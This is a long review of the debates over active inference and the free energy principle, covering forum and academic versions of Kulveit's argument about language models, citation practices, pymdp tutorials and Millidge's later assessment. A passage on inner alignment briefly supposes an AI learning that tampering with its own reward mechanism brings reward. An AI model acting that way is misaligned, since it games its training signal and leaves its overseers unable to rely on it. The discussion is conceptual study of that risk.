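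The DishBrain study that tailcalled had spent time on would not have changed either man's position. When someone later asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind about the cortex if the result held up, he said no. The cortex has an elaborate structure, and he thought loose neurons in a dish could reveal no more about its algorithm than a heap of car parts reveals about driving. He also accused FEP theorists of changing the meaning of "surprise" so that it includes hunger when they explain why animals leave dark rooms but means an unpredictable signal when they explain Pong. A defender could reply that random stimulation is surprising under any model the cells might have. Leventov said that the FEP needs no evidence because it is a mathematical tool, and that DishBrain was a side issue.

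### The letters in *Neuron*

The letters Leventov linked to were probably the pair that *Neuron* published on 1 March 2023, two days before his post. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers respond to the original article's claims and discuss why many scientists had reacted badly to it. Two of them wrote the letter, and the others commented on it and signed. Judging by the reply, the group accused Kagan's team of overselling the work, using unsupported terms and leaving out earlier research.

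In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues answered that they had meant to be "deflationary". The original article had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They said that FEP researchers use "sentience" technically, as they do "surprise" and "belief". They admitted that the citations were missing and blamed lack of space. They also proposed that papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard definitions.

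A glossary would help, but a technical definition doesn't stop people from giving the words in a title their ordinary meaning. When the article came out, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the work "super cool" but unsurprising, and told the public not to worry because these were simple circuit responses. The expert accepted the finding but rejected what most people would take "sentience" to mean.

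Byrnes used this criticism carelessly too. He said in a comment that the DishBrain team had used "p-hacking and cherry-picking" to make the cells look as if they had learned, and linked to what he called a more official-looking criticism, probably the same letter. Another reader pointed out that the linked criticism was entirely about words like "sentience" and didn't analyze the experiment. Byrnes agreed and thanked the reader.

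### Two rules for deciding whom to trust

tailcalled admitted to not knowing enough neuroscience to judge between Leventov's explanation and one Byrnes might give, and so fell back on a rule. Active inference theorists write a lot that is incomprehensible, Byrnes writes a lot that is easy to follow, and the ability to explain something simply is usually a good sign of understanding it. Leventov had the opposite rule for philosophical writing about AI safety. He pays attention to posts that cite sources and show some acquaintance with analytic philosophy.

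tailcalled's rule works because it's hard to explain a mechanism clearly without understanding it. But it is evidence only about the thing explained. Byrnes explains thermostats very well, which is a good reason to trust him on thermostats and a much weaker one to trust his account of the FEP. The rule also rewards arguments that are simple because they leave something out. The dark room objection takes one sentence and goes wrong by dropping the phrase "given a generative model", and the correct reply is longer and duller. Readers also find a text easier when they already know its vocabulary and agree with it. tailcalled, who had run into the same problems with the FEP, said that Byrnes's points therefore needed no argument.

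Leventov's rule would catch a writer who spends a week reinventing a distinction that philosophers made decades ago. It fails when the writer hasn't read the sources, as with DishBrain, or can't say what they show, as with the five papers on representation. It also screens out people who make a good argument in their own words. Byrnes didn't need the term "enactivism" to ask what a sticky thermostat does. A field whose members mostly cite one another can follow the rule completely and still be wrong. Still, citations help readers check claims if they look them up, and tailcalled could examine the DishBrain figures only because Leventov had cited the paper.

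Leventov tried to keep his explanation simple. He told tailcalled that a goal is simply a probability distribution over future observations, and that the agent plans so as to minimise a quantity "called 'expected free energy', but it doesn't matter". tailcalled asked why he didn't just use a utility function, and later called the answers obscurantism. Leventov's definition is short and clear, but tailcalled also had a point, because the quantity does matter. Two agents with the same distribution can choose different actions if one minimises expected free energy and the other maximises expected log probability. Explaining this difference would have answered tailcalled's question, but Leventov left it out to make his explanation easier.

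### Beck's defence

Jeff Beck, who commented under Byrnes's post, defended the FEP without denying that it is a tautology. In his view, its proponents want a mathematical definition of an agent, or of any other thing, that is consistent with physics, and definitions aren't supposed to be falsifiable. He compared the project to set theory, where mathematicians had assumed that any property defines a set until they tried to formalise the idea and found a contradiction. The ordinary notion of a belief might contain a similar flaw, and nobody will know until someone writes down how matter can have beliefs.

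He thought the usual RL definition of an agent was inadequate because it doesn't specify where the agent ends, whether at the skull, the fingertips or the things on the desk, and because it mixes up beliefs and rewards. Suppose somebody keeps checking the fridge for cake. They might be 90% sure it is there and value it at 10, or 30% sure and value it at 30. The expected value is 9 either way, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which is true.

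Beck prefers to define an agent by the statistics of its boundary, meaning how often each combination of observation and action occurs. Under this definition, a person who loves cake and one who merely expects it are the same type of agent. That removes the ambiguity, but an alignment researcher may want to know the difference between them, since they could behave very differently in a new kitchen. Beck himself said that replacing rewards with surprise doesn't quite work, for technical reasons.

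Byrnes said he would be interested if FEP theorists produced a definition that counted him as an agent and excluded rocks and flames. He would then try to restate it without the FEP, and if he couldn't, he would have his first good reason to talk about the FEP. But he didn't think he needed a definition, because if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could predict what it would do without deciding whether it had beliefs. Beck saw the difficulty of finding an agent's boundary as a reason to look for a better definition, but Byrnes saw it as a sign that the boundary is arbitrary.

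Beck also suggested that, for AI safety, developers could record which actions people take and what results, train an AI to reproduce that pattern, and then shift the results in a better direction while keeping the mix of actions human. Byrnes doubted that anyone could collect the data, because most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and the results people want from advanced AI include inventions that don't exist yet. He also said that he was confused about Beck's perspective and might not have followed an earlier answer, but his objection about the data didn't depend on Beck's notation.

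Beck agreed with Byrnes that the FEP has a big presentation problem. Its proponents start with the equations of physics and work towards information and belief, because they want to get from matter to mind. Beck said they could start with information and belief instead. Physicists can already derive many of their equations from information theory. For example, the maximum entropy principle gives the standard distribution over the states of a gas from its average energy alone, and a free energy appears in the result. Beck thought this approach could reduce the material on noisy, sparsely connected systems to a footnote in a much simpler derivation.

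That would spare readers the hardest pages of the usual argument. But those pages contain the steps that Biehl and colleagues disputed, and anyone who claims that cells and brains actually have the required boundaries would still have to defend the footnote.

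## One argument published as a forum post and as a workshop paper

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, wrote up one argument about active inference with colleagues for two audiences. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) presented it to LessWrong readers in April 2023. Later that year, *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) made much the same argument at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Its third author, Roman Leventov, had replied to Byrnes in March.

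A language model such as GPT learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. In active inference terms, the text is its sensory input and training is its perception, because training changes the model to fit the input. An active inference agent can also reduce its prediction errors by acting to make the input fit the model. Language models do a little of this too. People post a model's writing online, carry out its plans and pick up ideas from it, and some of the results end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. In 2023 this cycle took about a year. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore describe language models as active inference agents with a weak link between action and perception. They expect developers to strengthen the link, because models that adapt quickly to new information are commercially valuable. Models should then learn more about themselves,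 and the world's text should drift towards what they predict.

### What changed between the versions

| | LessWrong post | Workshop paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | GPT sits in a second cave, beyond Plato's, and listens to the people in the first | Language models are the most advanced general AI systems, and many people think them passive |
| Length without notes | Roughly 2,000 words | A little under 3,000 words |
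| Equations | None | None |
| Signs of confidence | A label on each of three sections, from "borderline obvious" to "Speculative" | Words such as "may" and "likely" |
| References | Six footnotes, plus links in the text | 30 numbered references |

The post takes much of its vocabulary from *Simulators*, a 2022 forum post that describes a language model as a simulator able to play many characters without being any of them. Kulveit and Hadshar provide a table of equivalents, in which a simulator is a generative model and the next token (a word or part of one) is a sensory input. They then restate the properties that *Simulators* lists for GPT in the language of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors. The translation is very helpful to a reader who already knows one of the two vocabularies, but a newcomer has to learn both to follow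 it. A newcomer will also run into a passing mention of "CFAR's 'inner simulator' technique", a mental exercise taught at workshops on reasoning.

The paper covers *Simulators* in two sentences of a survey of how researchers think about language models. The survey begins with Emily Bender and colleagues, who called the models "stochastic parrots" that produce text without any model of the world. The paper's readers need to know more machine learning, for example that RLHF means training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The paper also describes a model's outputs as the "action states" in its Markov blanket without defining that term, which refers to the boundary that Friston and his critics had argued about. An active inference researcher will understand this description at once, but a machine learning reviewer may not.

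The paper also joins an academic dispute that the post doesn't mention. Giovanni Pezzulo, Friston and others had argued that living things learn their models through purposeful interaction with the world, and that this gives what they learn a meaning that is missing in passive AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is mostly one of degree and may largely disappear as the feedback gets faster.

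Another addition is an account of why language models state falsehoods. It compares a model to someone who hears only other people's conversations, with the speakers, year and setting changing at random every few minutes. If somebody shouts that heretics must die, the listener can't tell whether this is history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and has to keep all three possibilities open to guess what comes next. On this view, a model's false statement is often a reasonable continuation of a text whose context the model has misjudged. Kulveit and colleagues suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly way and marking which words the model produced itself. A machine learning researcher could test both remedies without accepting anything about active inference.

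The workshop paper left out some of the forum post's points, including one about "fixed priors", which Kulveit and Hadshar had listed among the ways active inference agents differ from simulators. Fixed priors are beliefs that function as desires, such as the animal's stubborn expectation of being fed in the dark room example. Without this point, the paper's readers could easily miss that active inference places an agent's goals in its fixed priors.

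The two versions also differ in how confident they sound. The post labels as "Speculative" the claim that faster feedback will make models more self-aware, while the paper calls it "a straightforward prediction of the active inference frame". Both can be true, since a prediction may follow easily from a speculative theory, but someone who reads only the paper can't tell how far its authors trust the theory. In the post, Kulveit and Hadshar also warn that it is confusing to say GPT wants anything, and that their argument doesn't depend on its being an agent. The paper makes the stronger, or at least much less guarded, claim that active inference predicts closing the loop would "naturally cause LLMs to become more agentic".

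Kulveit had taken similar care in an earlier post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), which opens with a note on its "slightly unusual epistemic structure". The first part is his best guess about how human minds work, the second describes the problems such minds would pose for AI systems that try to learn human values, and the third lists research projects. A reader can reject the first part and still find the third useful. Conference papers have no standard place for such a note.

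### A question the missing equations hide

The phrase "free energy" never appears in the post, and in the paper variational free energy appears in parentheses as an alternative to prediction error. Leaving out the mathematics makes both versions easier to read, but it also hides a gap in the claim that models will reduce their prediction error by changing the world.

Training a language model minimises the average surprise of the next word, −ln p(o), as defined in the first section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write "e-mail" 10% of the time and "email" 90%, while an imperfect model predicts 30% and 70%. Now suppose the same model, unchanged, writes half of next year's text, so that "e-mail" rises to 20%.

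| | This year's text | Next year's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of "e-mail" | 10% | 20% |
| KL divergence of the text from the model's predictions | 0.116 | 0.026 |
| Entropy of the text | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| Average surprise | 0.441 | 0.526 |

The world's text has moved closer to the model's distribution, reducing the KL divergence by more than three-quarters. But the model's average surprise has risen because the text has become less predictable. To lower its average surprise by acting, the model would have to make the world's text less varied.

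Kulveit and Hadshar describe a way this could happen. One of a model's internal computations produces an unusually good explanation of a mathematical formula, people learn it from ChatGPT, and it spreads to papers and blogs. If the next model has or discovers the same computation, training reinforces it because it now predicts the text well. This seems plausible for a good explanation, which may replace several worse ones. For "e-mail", the pull towards the model and the reduction in error do not occur together, and anyone who wrote down the quantity would have had to specify which of the two the argument was about.

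### Comments, links and citations

Janus, who wrote *Simulators* under that pseudonym, called the post very well structured and agreed with its translation. Janus hadn't known about active inference or predictive processing when writing *Simulators*, so an alignment theorist and active inference researchers had arrived at similar ideas about prediction in different words, as Wentworth and Friston had about utility.

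Janus was still puzzled about goals and wasn't sure where animals get their "optimism bias", the tendency to predict good outcomes and then bring them about. The reply in the comments was close to Sennesh's 2018 answer about built-in expectations, but added that specific goals, such as those about raincoats, grow out of these expectations. Janus also suggested aligning a model by making it believe that everything will turn out fine by human standards and then letting it act on that belief. Janus admitted that this would still require solving the whole alignment problem, presumably because someone would have to get the human standard of "fine" into the model.

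Alec Tschantz, an active inference researcher and a co-author of *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, liked the post but thought the loop was in one sense already closed. A language model adds to a conversation, then reads its own additions along with whatever the other person writes. Tschantz thought the model's probabilities over text could also count as its desires. Given "the cat sat on", it "wants" to observe "the mat" and writes the words itself. If an outside process kept inserting unlikely words into a history of tools, the model would steer back towards a likely history, or move on to the Bronze Age if the words were about bronze.

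Tschantz also cautioned about a possible difference between language models and most active inference models, whose internal states encode a probability distribution over the world. A language model outputs probabilities, but it is less obvious that its internal states encode beliefs in that way. Biehl and colleagues had raised a related doubt about how the FEP distinguishes the inside of a system from its boundary. The paper allows for a minimal version of the loop within a single conversation, which is close to Tschantz's first point, but it doesn't address his caution about internal states.

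Readers of the paper cannot easily discover any of this. The post now links to the paper in its first line, but the paper's 30 references do not include the post. Kulveit and colleagues used GPT-4 to edit the draft, suggest titles and simulate readers. They thank several people, but not Tschantz or Janus, who responded on LessWrong.

The post also lists 27 links to it, of which 11 come from comments and six date from 2026. The three highest-scoring pages that link to it are later posts by Kulveit himself, so the total overstates how far the idea has spread. One reader who nominated the post in LessWrong's review of 2023 didn't remember reading it the first time, but learned a lot on rereading it and remarked that the content seemed obvious now but hadn't been then. To find out how the paper was received, a reader has to consult a citation index, where a citation may be no more than a number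 in a list. Kulveit also discusses the argument in episode 32 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety.

### What active inference researchers cite

Tschantz had already co-written a long paper on the future of AI, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a network of people and machines that share beliefs by active inference. The paper has twenty authors, and the company VERSES paid for all the work. The January 2024 version has 161 references in its main list.

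| Kind of reference | Number out of 161 |
| --- | --- |
| Friston is an author | 39 |
| AI risk, alignment or machine ethics | 4 |
| Posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | 0 |

The four works are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, an open letter on research priorities and an article on artificial morality. The introduction cites Bostrom for the terms "general" and "super" intelligence, and the other three are cited in support of a single sentence. A broader count could add two pieces by Abeba Birhane on bias and injustice in AI, and a sceptical book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis.

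That sentence describes alignment as "aligning our value systems with those of hypothetical conscious AI agents". An alignment theorist would object to "conscious", since an AI can pursue the wrong goal whether or not it has experiences. Russell likewise says, in the book cited for that sentence, that the danger lies in competence, not consciousness. A footnote elsewhere in the paper explains that "sentient" doesn't mean conscious in the FEP literature, so the authors knew that such words can easily mislead readers.

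Friston and colleagues then treat alignment as part of "sympathetic intelligence", the ability to share parts of a generative model and take another's perspective. Their roadmap puts this one stage before superintelligence and gives it a timeframe of two years, compared with eight for the last stage. The obvious objection is that a system can understand people without caring about them, as a con artist understands a victim. The paper mentions the need to avoid outcomes like those between predators and prey, but it doesn't explain what would prevent them. The orthogonality thesis, which Alexander had asked about in 2018, is a general form of this objection, and Bostrom defends it at length in *Superintelligence*, so Friston and colleagues could have found it without reading LessWrong.

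At least two of the twenty authors, Tschantz and Beren Millidge, read LessWrong anyway. Millidge wrote in *Computational anatomy of human values* (April 2023) that many of his ideas were "heavily inspired" by Byrnes and by the researchers who developed shard theory, an account of how training forms values, largely on the forums. The version of *Designing Ecosystems* with no forum references came out nine months later. Its missing citations therefore can't show that none of its authors had read the forum work, or how much most of them had read. A rule against informal sources can't explain the missing citations either, because the paper's second reference is a web page by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm.

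A citation doesn't prove careful reading either, as the sentence about conscious AI suggests. How authors use an idea is better evidence. In *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment*, Safron and colleagues (2022) use alignment theory's own terms to disagree with it. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that pursues a goal that may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two goals match, and outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right training goal. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced this use of "mesa-optimiser" and "inner alignment" in 2019, in work they released as both a preprint and a series of forum posts.

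Alignment theorists usually treat mesa-optimisers as a danger. Safron and colleagues suggest that they may be "one of the most promising approaches to AI safety", since brains also learn their goals and a designer might cultivate good ones. They also claim that intelligence and values are entangled rather than orthogonal in active inference agents, which would make high intelligence with inhuman values less likely. In the abstract they assert this more than they argue for it, and the con artist is as much a problem for their argument as for Friston's, but an alignment theorist could tell exactly which claims to dispute.

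SciSpace, a literature index, lists five of the paper's references beside its abstract. Two are the books by Bostrom and Russell, and none is a forum post. Five references are too few to estimate what share of the full list comes from alignment theory, and the paper's vocabulary is more informative than a count would be. Vocabulary is also more informative for Wen (2025). *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* proposes that an AI should hold its beliefs in ordinary language so that people can inspect them. Wen, who works at IBM, also uses the phrase "embedded agency", the title of the series that had confused a newcomer to the Alignment Forum.

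Forum writers cite Friston's side more often than it cites them. Kulveit and Hadshar quote *Designing Ecosystems* in a footnote, and LessWrong's wiki page *Free energy principle* lists it as a reference. The LessWrong essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* begins from a list of papers that includes another by Safron and colleagues. These citations may reflect the enthusiasm of a few people, notably Leventov, more than the habits of the whole site.

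### Why alignment writing is hard for outsiders

A neuroscientist trying to cite alignment theory properly would have trouble working out what to cite. LessWrong's topic page *Inner alignment* lists posts from 2018 to 2026. In one of the earliest, Christiano asks whether minimal circuits are "daemon-free", where a daemon is roughly what later writers call a mesa-optimiser. Richard Ngo offered three framings of the difference between outer and inner misalignment in 2022, and in 2025 another author asked whether inner alignment was now a solved problem. The neuroscientist could miss the older discussion by searching only for the newer terms, and couldn't tell from the titles which post, if any, most researchers now accept.

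Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, rejects the usual two-step division of labour. Developers first write a loss function (the score that training minimises) that captures what they want, then use it to train an AI that cares only about optimising that objective. Turner thinks each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. He calls the first step "robust grading" and writes that loss functions "chisel circuits", meaning roughly that training shapes the mechanisms inside a network and needn't install the score as its goal. Anyone who has trained a neural network can understand that idea, but they first have to work out the metaphor. The post is one of the longest on the page, at 47 minutes by the site's estimate, and has 23 comments and three reviews.

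The terms can also change meaning. Some AI designs include a learned value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will bring, and for such systems "inner alignment" sometimes means that the estimates are accurate. In that sense, an AI would become more inner aligned by correctly learning that tampering with its own reward mechanism would bring reward, though most people would want the phrase to imply the opposite. As with expected free energy, readers can't tell from the name alone which quantity an author means.

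Links help with some of this. A forum author can send readers straight to the post that introduced a term, whereas a journal reader who follows a reference may find a paywall. But a linked post can take 47 minutes to read, which is a lot of reading for one reference. In Kulveit and Hadshar's post, one footnote gives the authors, journal and year of a 2009 paper that Friston co-wrote, while another just points to a post on Twitter.

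Alignment researchers disagree about how much academic publishing would help. Tschantz's comment is a good example of what the Alignment Forum's founders hoped immediate posting would bring. But Kulveit's paper gives some support to the people behind the Alignment Journal, because the academic version addresses Pezzulo and colleagues' objection directly and includes full references. For a claim about self-awareness, it cites page 112 of Friston's 2019 monograph. The monograph has known faults, but the page number at least lets readers check the source.

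A preprint gives other researchers something stable to cite, but it doesn't by itself bring reviewers, and it rarely has comments underneath. Authors also have to spend time on material their first readers didn't need. About a sixth of the text of *Predictive Minds* surveys other people's views. That survey may be the most useful part for a neuroscientist who has never heard of *Simulators*, but most LessWrong readers could skip it.

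More recently, a LessWrong author used active inference to connect alignment, art and empathy. The author published the theory as a post, a plain-English explanation, a full list of findings, simulation code and an academic preprint. Nearly all of this material is labeled passage by passage, with tiers such as "Curator" and "Polished". The preprint has no labels because the publication requirements didn't allow them.

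## Tutorials, code and what fluent readers concluded

In a 2018 comment on Alexander's post, jamii offered to look at active inference again if somebody produced a Python notebook that solved a standard problem. People have since written notebooks, a textbook and several guides. If bad writing was the main obstacle for readers, these should have changed some minds. This is only a rough test, since most people who work through a tutorial were already curious.

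### A bandit in four arrays

*pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) presents a free Python package for building active inference agents. Until then, the most popular software was a single large function in SPM, a package for analysing brain scans. SPM runs on MATLAB, which needs a paid licence, and anyone who wanted an unusual agent had to edit the function by hand or set undocumented flags. jamii had looked for Friston's code in 2018 and found none. Some of it was probably already in SPM, but few outsiders would look in a brain imaging package for code that simulates slot machines.

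A pymdp user specifies an agent with four arrays of numbers. Heins uses them in *Tutorial 2* to build a gambler that faces two slot machines, or "arms". One arm is better, but the gambler doesn't know which. Each round, it can play an arm, ask for a hint or do nothing.

| Array | What it specifies | In the bandit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | How likely the agent takes each observation to be in each hidden state | It assumes that the better arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that a hint is right 70% of the time |
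| B | How actions change the hidden state | The better arm never changes, and every move succeeds |
| C | How much the agent prefers each observation | 2 for a reward, −4 for a loss, 0 for neither |
| D | What the agent believes at the start | Each arm has a 50% chance of being the better one |

The C array in pymdp holds relative log probabilities, which needn't form a proper distribution. Christiano's formula turns values of 2 for a reward, −4 for a loss and 0 for neither into preferences of 87.9%, 0.2% and 11.9%. So when tailcalled asked Leventov why he didn't just use a utility function, one possible answer was that pymdp users do enter one, as the C array.

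The package scores each action by adding its expected utility to its information gain, which is expected free energy with the sign flipped. (pymdp's *Tutorial 1* uses the other split, into risk and ambiguity, so a beginner meets both.) Before any hint, playing an arm has an expected utility of −1, the average of 2 and −4, and an information gain of 0.193. A hint has a utility of 0 and an information gain of 0.082. If the hints favour the right arm, the totals change like this:

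| Action | Before any hint | After one hint | After two hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for a hint | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| Play the right arm | −0.807 | −0.116 | 0.346 |
| Play the left arm | −0.807 | −1.556 | −2.137 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher score is better here, so the agent should ask for a hint twice and then play the right arm. In the run Heins prints, it does that and wins six of the remaining eight rounds. He then changes the value of a loss from −4 to 0. Playing an arm now scores 1.193, so the agent doesn't ask for hints. It plays the left arm, loses, switches to the right arm and wins nine times in a row.

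A reader can check every number here with a pocket calculator, which was not true of Friston's papers. The example also makes it easier to judge what Sennesh told jamii in the 2018 thread, that free energy measures exploring and exploiting in the same units. He said it therefore prescribes how to trade one against the other once somebody has specified how concentrated the goal is. The trade-off depends heavily on that specification. If we divide the original C array by ten, playing an arm scores 0.093 and a hint still scores 0.082, so the agent plays at once.

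### What the notebook leaves open

jamii had asked for a standard problem, and this is a modified one. Heins took the task, including the hint, from a 2022 tutorial by Ryan Smith and colleagues. His agent also starts with fixed assumptions about the payout rates, 80% for one arm and 20% for the other, though in the first printed run the better arm really pays 70% of the time. In the usual bandit problem, the gambler has to learn the rates. The package has functions for learning the A array and for valuing what the agent would learn about it, so a user could build the usual version, but the notebook doesn't.

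| Complaint in 2018 | What pymdp does about it |
| --- | --- |
| Few worked examples | Supplies several, with every number |
| No released code | Supplies it, free |
| Skipped steps and inconsistent symbols | Fixes the meaning and shape of each array |
| Papers that implement different models | Puts many models in one framework, though its default inference method differs from SPM's |
| No standard problem solved | Solves a modified bandit |
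| No comparison with existing methods | Makes one easy to run, but the bandit notebook doesn't include one |

The prose can still mislead. Heins and colleagues write that an agent considers plans "inversely proportional" to their expected free energy, but the accompanying formula uses an exponential. If two plans have expected free energies of 1 and 2, the first is twice as probable as the second according to the prose, but about 2.7 times as probable according to the formula. Readers can at least check the code to see which one the program uses.

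The missing comparison is more serious. Heins says that active inference handles the trade-off particularly well compared with simple reinforcement learning (RL) schemes, such as one that usually picks the best-looking arm and occasionally picks at random, but he doesn't run any of these schemes. The package does let users switch off information gain, which leaves only Christiano's expected log probability. Without information gain, the agent has no reason to prefer a hint to doing nothing, since both score 0.

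But that is partly because this agent looks only one step ahead. An agent that planned all ten rounds could take free hints until it was confident and then play at a profit. It would need no separate term for curiosity, because the hints would help it win later. So the notebook shows that active inference can solve the problem, but not that it solves it better than the alternatives.

Another example in the article by Heins and colleagues involves a disagreement that also arose over the coin toss in the third section. Their agent has two actions. One puts it in either of two states at random, and it can then see which. The other always puts it in a third state. The agent prefers all states equally, so only information gain can separate the actions. The random action scores 0.693 and the certain one scores 0, so the agent always chooses the random action, making an unnecessary coin toss and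 learning its result.

The preferences may be equal only to keep the example short. Still, a critic who thinks this is a silly way for an agent to behave can now point to a program that does it, and a defender can't reply that the critic misread the notation.

### What the guides repaired

The 2022 textbook *Active Inference*, by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, gives newcomers a single place to start. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan asked Kulveit to explain the theory, and Kulveit referred listeners to the book. He called it "at least decent", with some chapters that are relatively easy to read, and called the presentation of many of the original papers "sort of horrible". He later said that the mathematics isn't finished enough to write down in a textbook.

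He compared it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were unsure which formulations were equivalent. That's a fair defence of a young theory, but the two main formulations of quantum mechanics soon gave the same energy levels for hydrogen. The formulas for expected free energy can still give different answers, as they did for the cat, and the textbook's justification for one of the definitions doesn't change that.

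Millidge and colleagues wrote their walkthrough because there were already good tutorials on active inference but few on the central claims of the FEP. They assume readers know linear algebra, probability and basic differential equations, and they try to show every step. This addresses jamii's complaint about skipped mathematics. However, they explain the argument from Friston's 2019 monograph, which takes as an axiom that the system has a steady state. Friston and his co-authors posted the treatment based on paths about three months after the walkthrough's October 2021 version.

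That treatment came in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, which makes several of the disputed steps true by definition. This makes the argument easier to check, but accepting it commits a doubter to less about what cells and brains do.

Someone who had discovered the theory through Alexander's post started a beginners' guide in 2020. The opening part derives the bound on surprise line by line, using the example of a body that keeps itself at 37°C, and warns that Friston's notation takes some getting used to. It then states that a system in a steady state must minimise its free energy. The derivation doesn't support that last claim, which needs the much longer argument that Biehl and colleagues disputed. A reader could follow the derivation and wrongly think they had seen a proof of the FEP.

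The Active Inference Institute runs study groups where readers can ask questions when they get stuck. That should help, though by Sennesh's account it wasn't enough for the researchers at MIRI. A 2024 workshop called ACT2Infer worked on restating the theory in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. This might settle which definitions are equivalent, but readers who already struggle with Friston's symbols would have to learn another set.

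The pymdp package has changed too. The agent in its *T-Maze Demo* runs on a new version built for JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. The documentation now lists the older version under "Legacy" and includes a guide to switching versions. A similar guide would have helped readers keep up with the FEP's derivation in 2022.

All of these mainly help readers understand the theory. Better notation can't show why anyone should expect brains to work this way, which Charlie Steiner had asked in 2018.

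### Millidge after the mathematics

Few people can read the theory as fluently as Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the walkthrough, the package and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, and contributed to a technical critique. He began his doctorate hoping that active inference would fix what he found unsatisfying in reinforcement learning. By 2024, he had concluded that the two differ very little and that active inference has no special advantage on practical tasks.

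When Millidge started, active inference agents mostly solved small grid worlds, using tables of probabilities much like pymdp's. He replaced the tables with neural networks, and the new agents did about as well as ordinary deep RL. He then realised that the size of problem an agent can handle depends on how the modeller represents the world and has little to do with active inference itself.

Millidge next asked how active inference differed from reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers already knew how to rewrite RL as Bayesian inference, an approach called control as inference. He found that active inference does nearly the same thing but puts the reward into the probabilistic model in a slightly different way. Algorithms from either framework can be adapted to the other. One could even describe RL methods as a subset of active inference, but that would not give engineers anything new to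 build.

Active inference theorists say that their agents have a principled reason to explore, because information gain follows from the mathematics. Millidge tried to derive expected free energy from standard Bayesian reasoning and concluded that it doesn't follow directly. In his view, the published derivations were either wrong or largely assumed their conclusion.

The curiosity has the same source as the preference for tossing a coin in the third section. An agent that tries to match its outcomes to a preferred distribution gets credit for variety in them, H[q(o)], which has two parts:

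H[q(o)] = information gain + ambiguity

When the gambler plays an arm before any hint, the variety of outcomes is 0.693. Of this, 0.193 is information the gambler can learn from and 0.500 is noise. Expected free energy adds the noise back as a penalty, called ambiguity, which cancels the credit for noise and leaves the information gain.

An agent that only maximises expected log probability gets no such credit. Millidge calls this an evidence objective, and calls matching a distribution a divergence objective. The curiosity comes from choosing a divergence objective, which Bayes' theorem doesn't require.

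His conclusion can be reconciled with the article on pymdp, where he and his co-authors wrote that information gain gives agents "a degree of superior exploration capacity" over standard RL agents. A basic RL agent may explore badly, but a programmer can add a bonus for exploring, and Millidge came to think that in practice this works just as well. The remaining disagreement is about whether a principled reason for the bonus is worth much. It may be worth a lot to somebody who wants to explain why animals are curious, but probably not to somebody who wants to win at a video game.

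Millidge also considers the evidence from neuroscience quite weak. He found the mathematics convoluted, but his objections are not about legibility, and they became more specific as he mastered the mathematics. He still sees value in Bayesian ways of describing action and thinks alignment researchers undervalue them, because many of the failures they fear, such as an AI pushing a badly specified goal to extremes, come from too little uncertainty about the goal.

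Millidge is one person, and he says his knowledge of the field dates from 2021 and earlier. A defender could point to later derivations of expected free energy, though Leventov looked at one and wasn't convinced either. Millidge's conclusions were also spread across several papers and a long thesis for years, so an alignment researcher who wanted an expert's verdict would have had trouble finding it.

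### Filan and the picture of the cup

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, came to active inference from alignment research, which he knows well. He had read Kulveit's paper on language models but was puzzled by the claim that the brain perceives and acts by the same method. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire doesn't, the world should change. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Filan didn't see how reducing prediction error could change both beliefs and the world in the right way.

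Kulveit saw no problem. He answered that the brain can start from a future in which the person is holding a cup and infer where their muscles are likely to be on the way there. Filan later returned to the point and asked what makes an eye different from a hand. He imagined someone who strongly predicts holding a cup and has a picture of their own hand holding it beside them. Looking at the picture would, in a way, make the prediction come true, but it isn't what the person is supposed to do.

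The example confused Kulveit at first. He then talked about the rubber hand illusion, in which people start to treat a fake hand as their own if they see it stroked while feeling the same strokes on their real, hidden hand. Filan said he wasn't asking whether such pictures exist. He suggested his own answer, that the brain sends predictions to both the eye and the muscle, and the eye sends back an error while the muscle carries out the prediction.

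Kulveit agreed, and said the difference lies "on the boundary" of the body. He said that muscles that couldn't contract and only reported their position would be sense organs like any other. If they could contract slightly, a muscle at 0.6 that received a prediction of 0.75 would move to close the gap. Perception would then have turned into action with hardly any change in the brain. Filan said this made sense to him.

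So part of the difficulty was that the work was hard to follow, and one good example cleared that up. I don't think the example solves the problem of the picture, though. Eyes have muscles too, and the person can act by turning them towards the picture, which reduces the error in what they see. If the agent prefers only the sight of a hand holding a cup, a good enough picture will satisfy it. To rule that out, the modeller has to add other preferences, such as for the warmth and weight of the cup, or define the preferences over hidden states, so that the agent prefers the cup to be there whatever it sees. In pymdp, the C array specifies preferences over observations.

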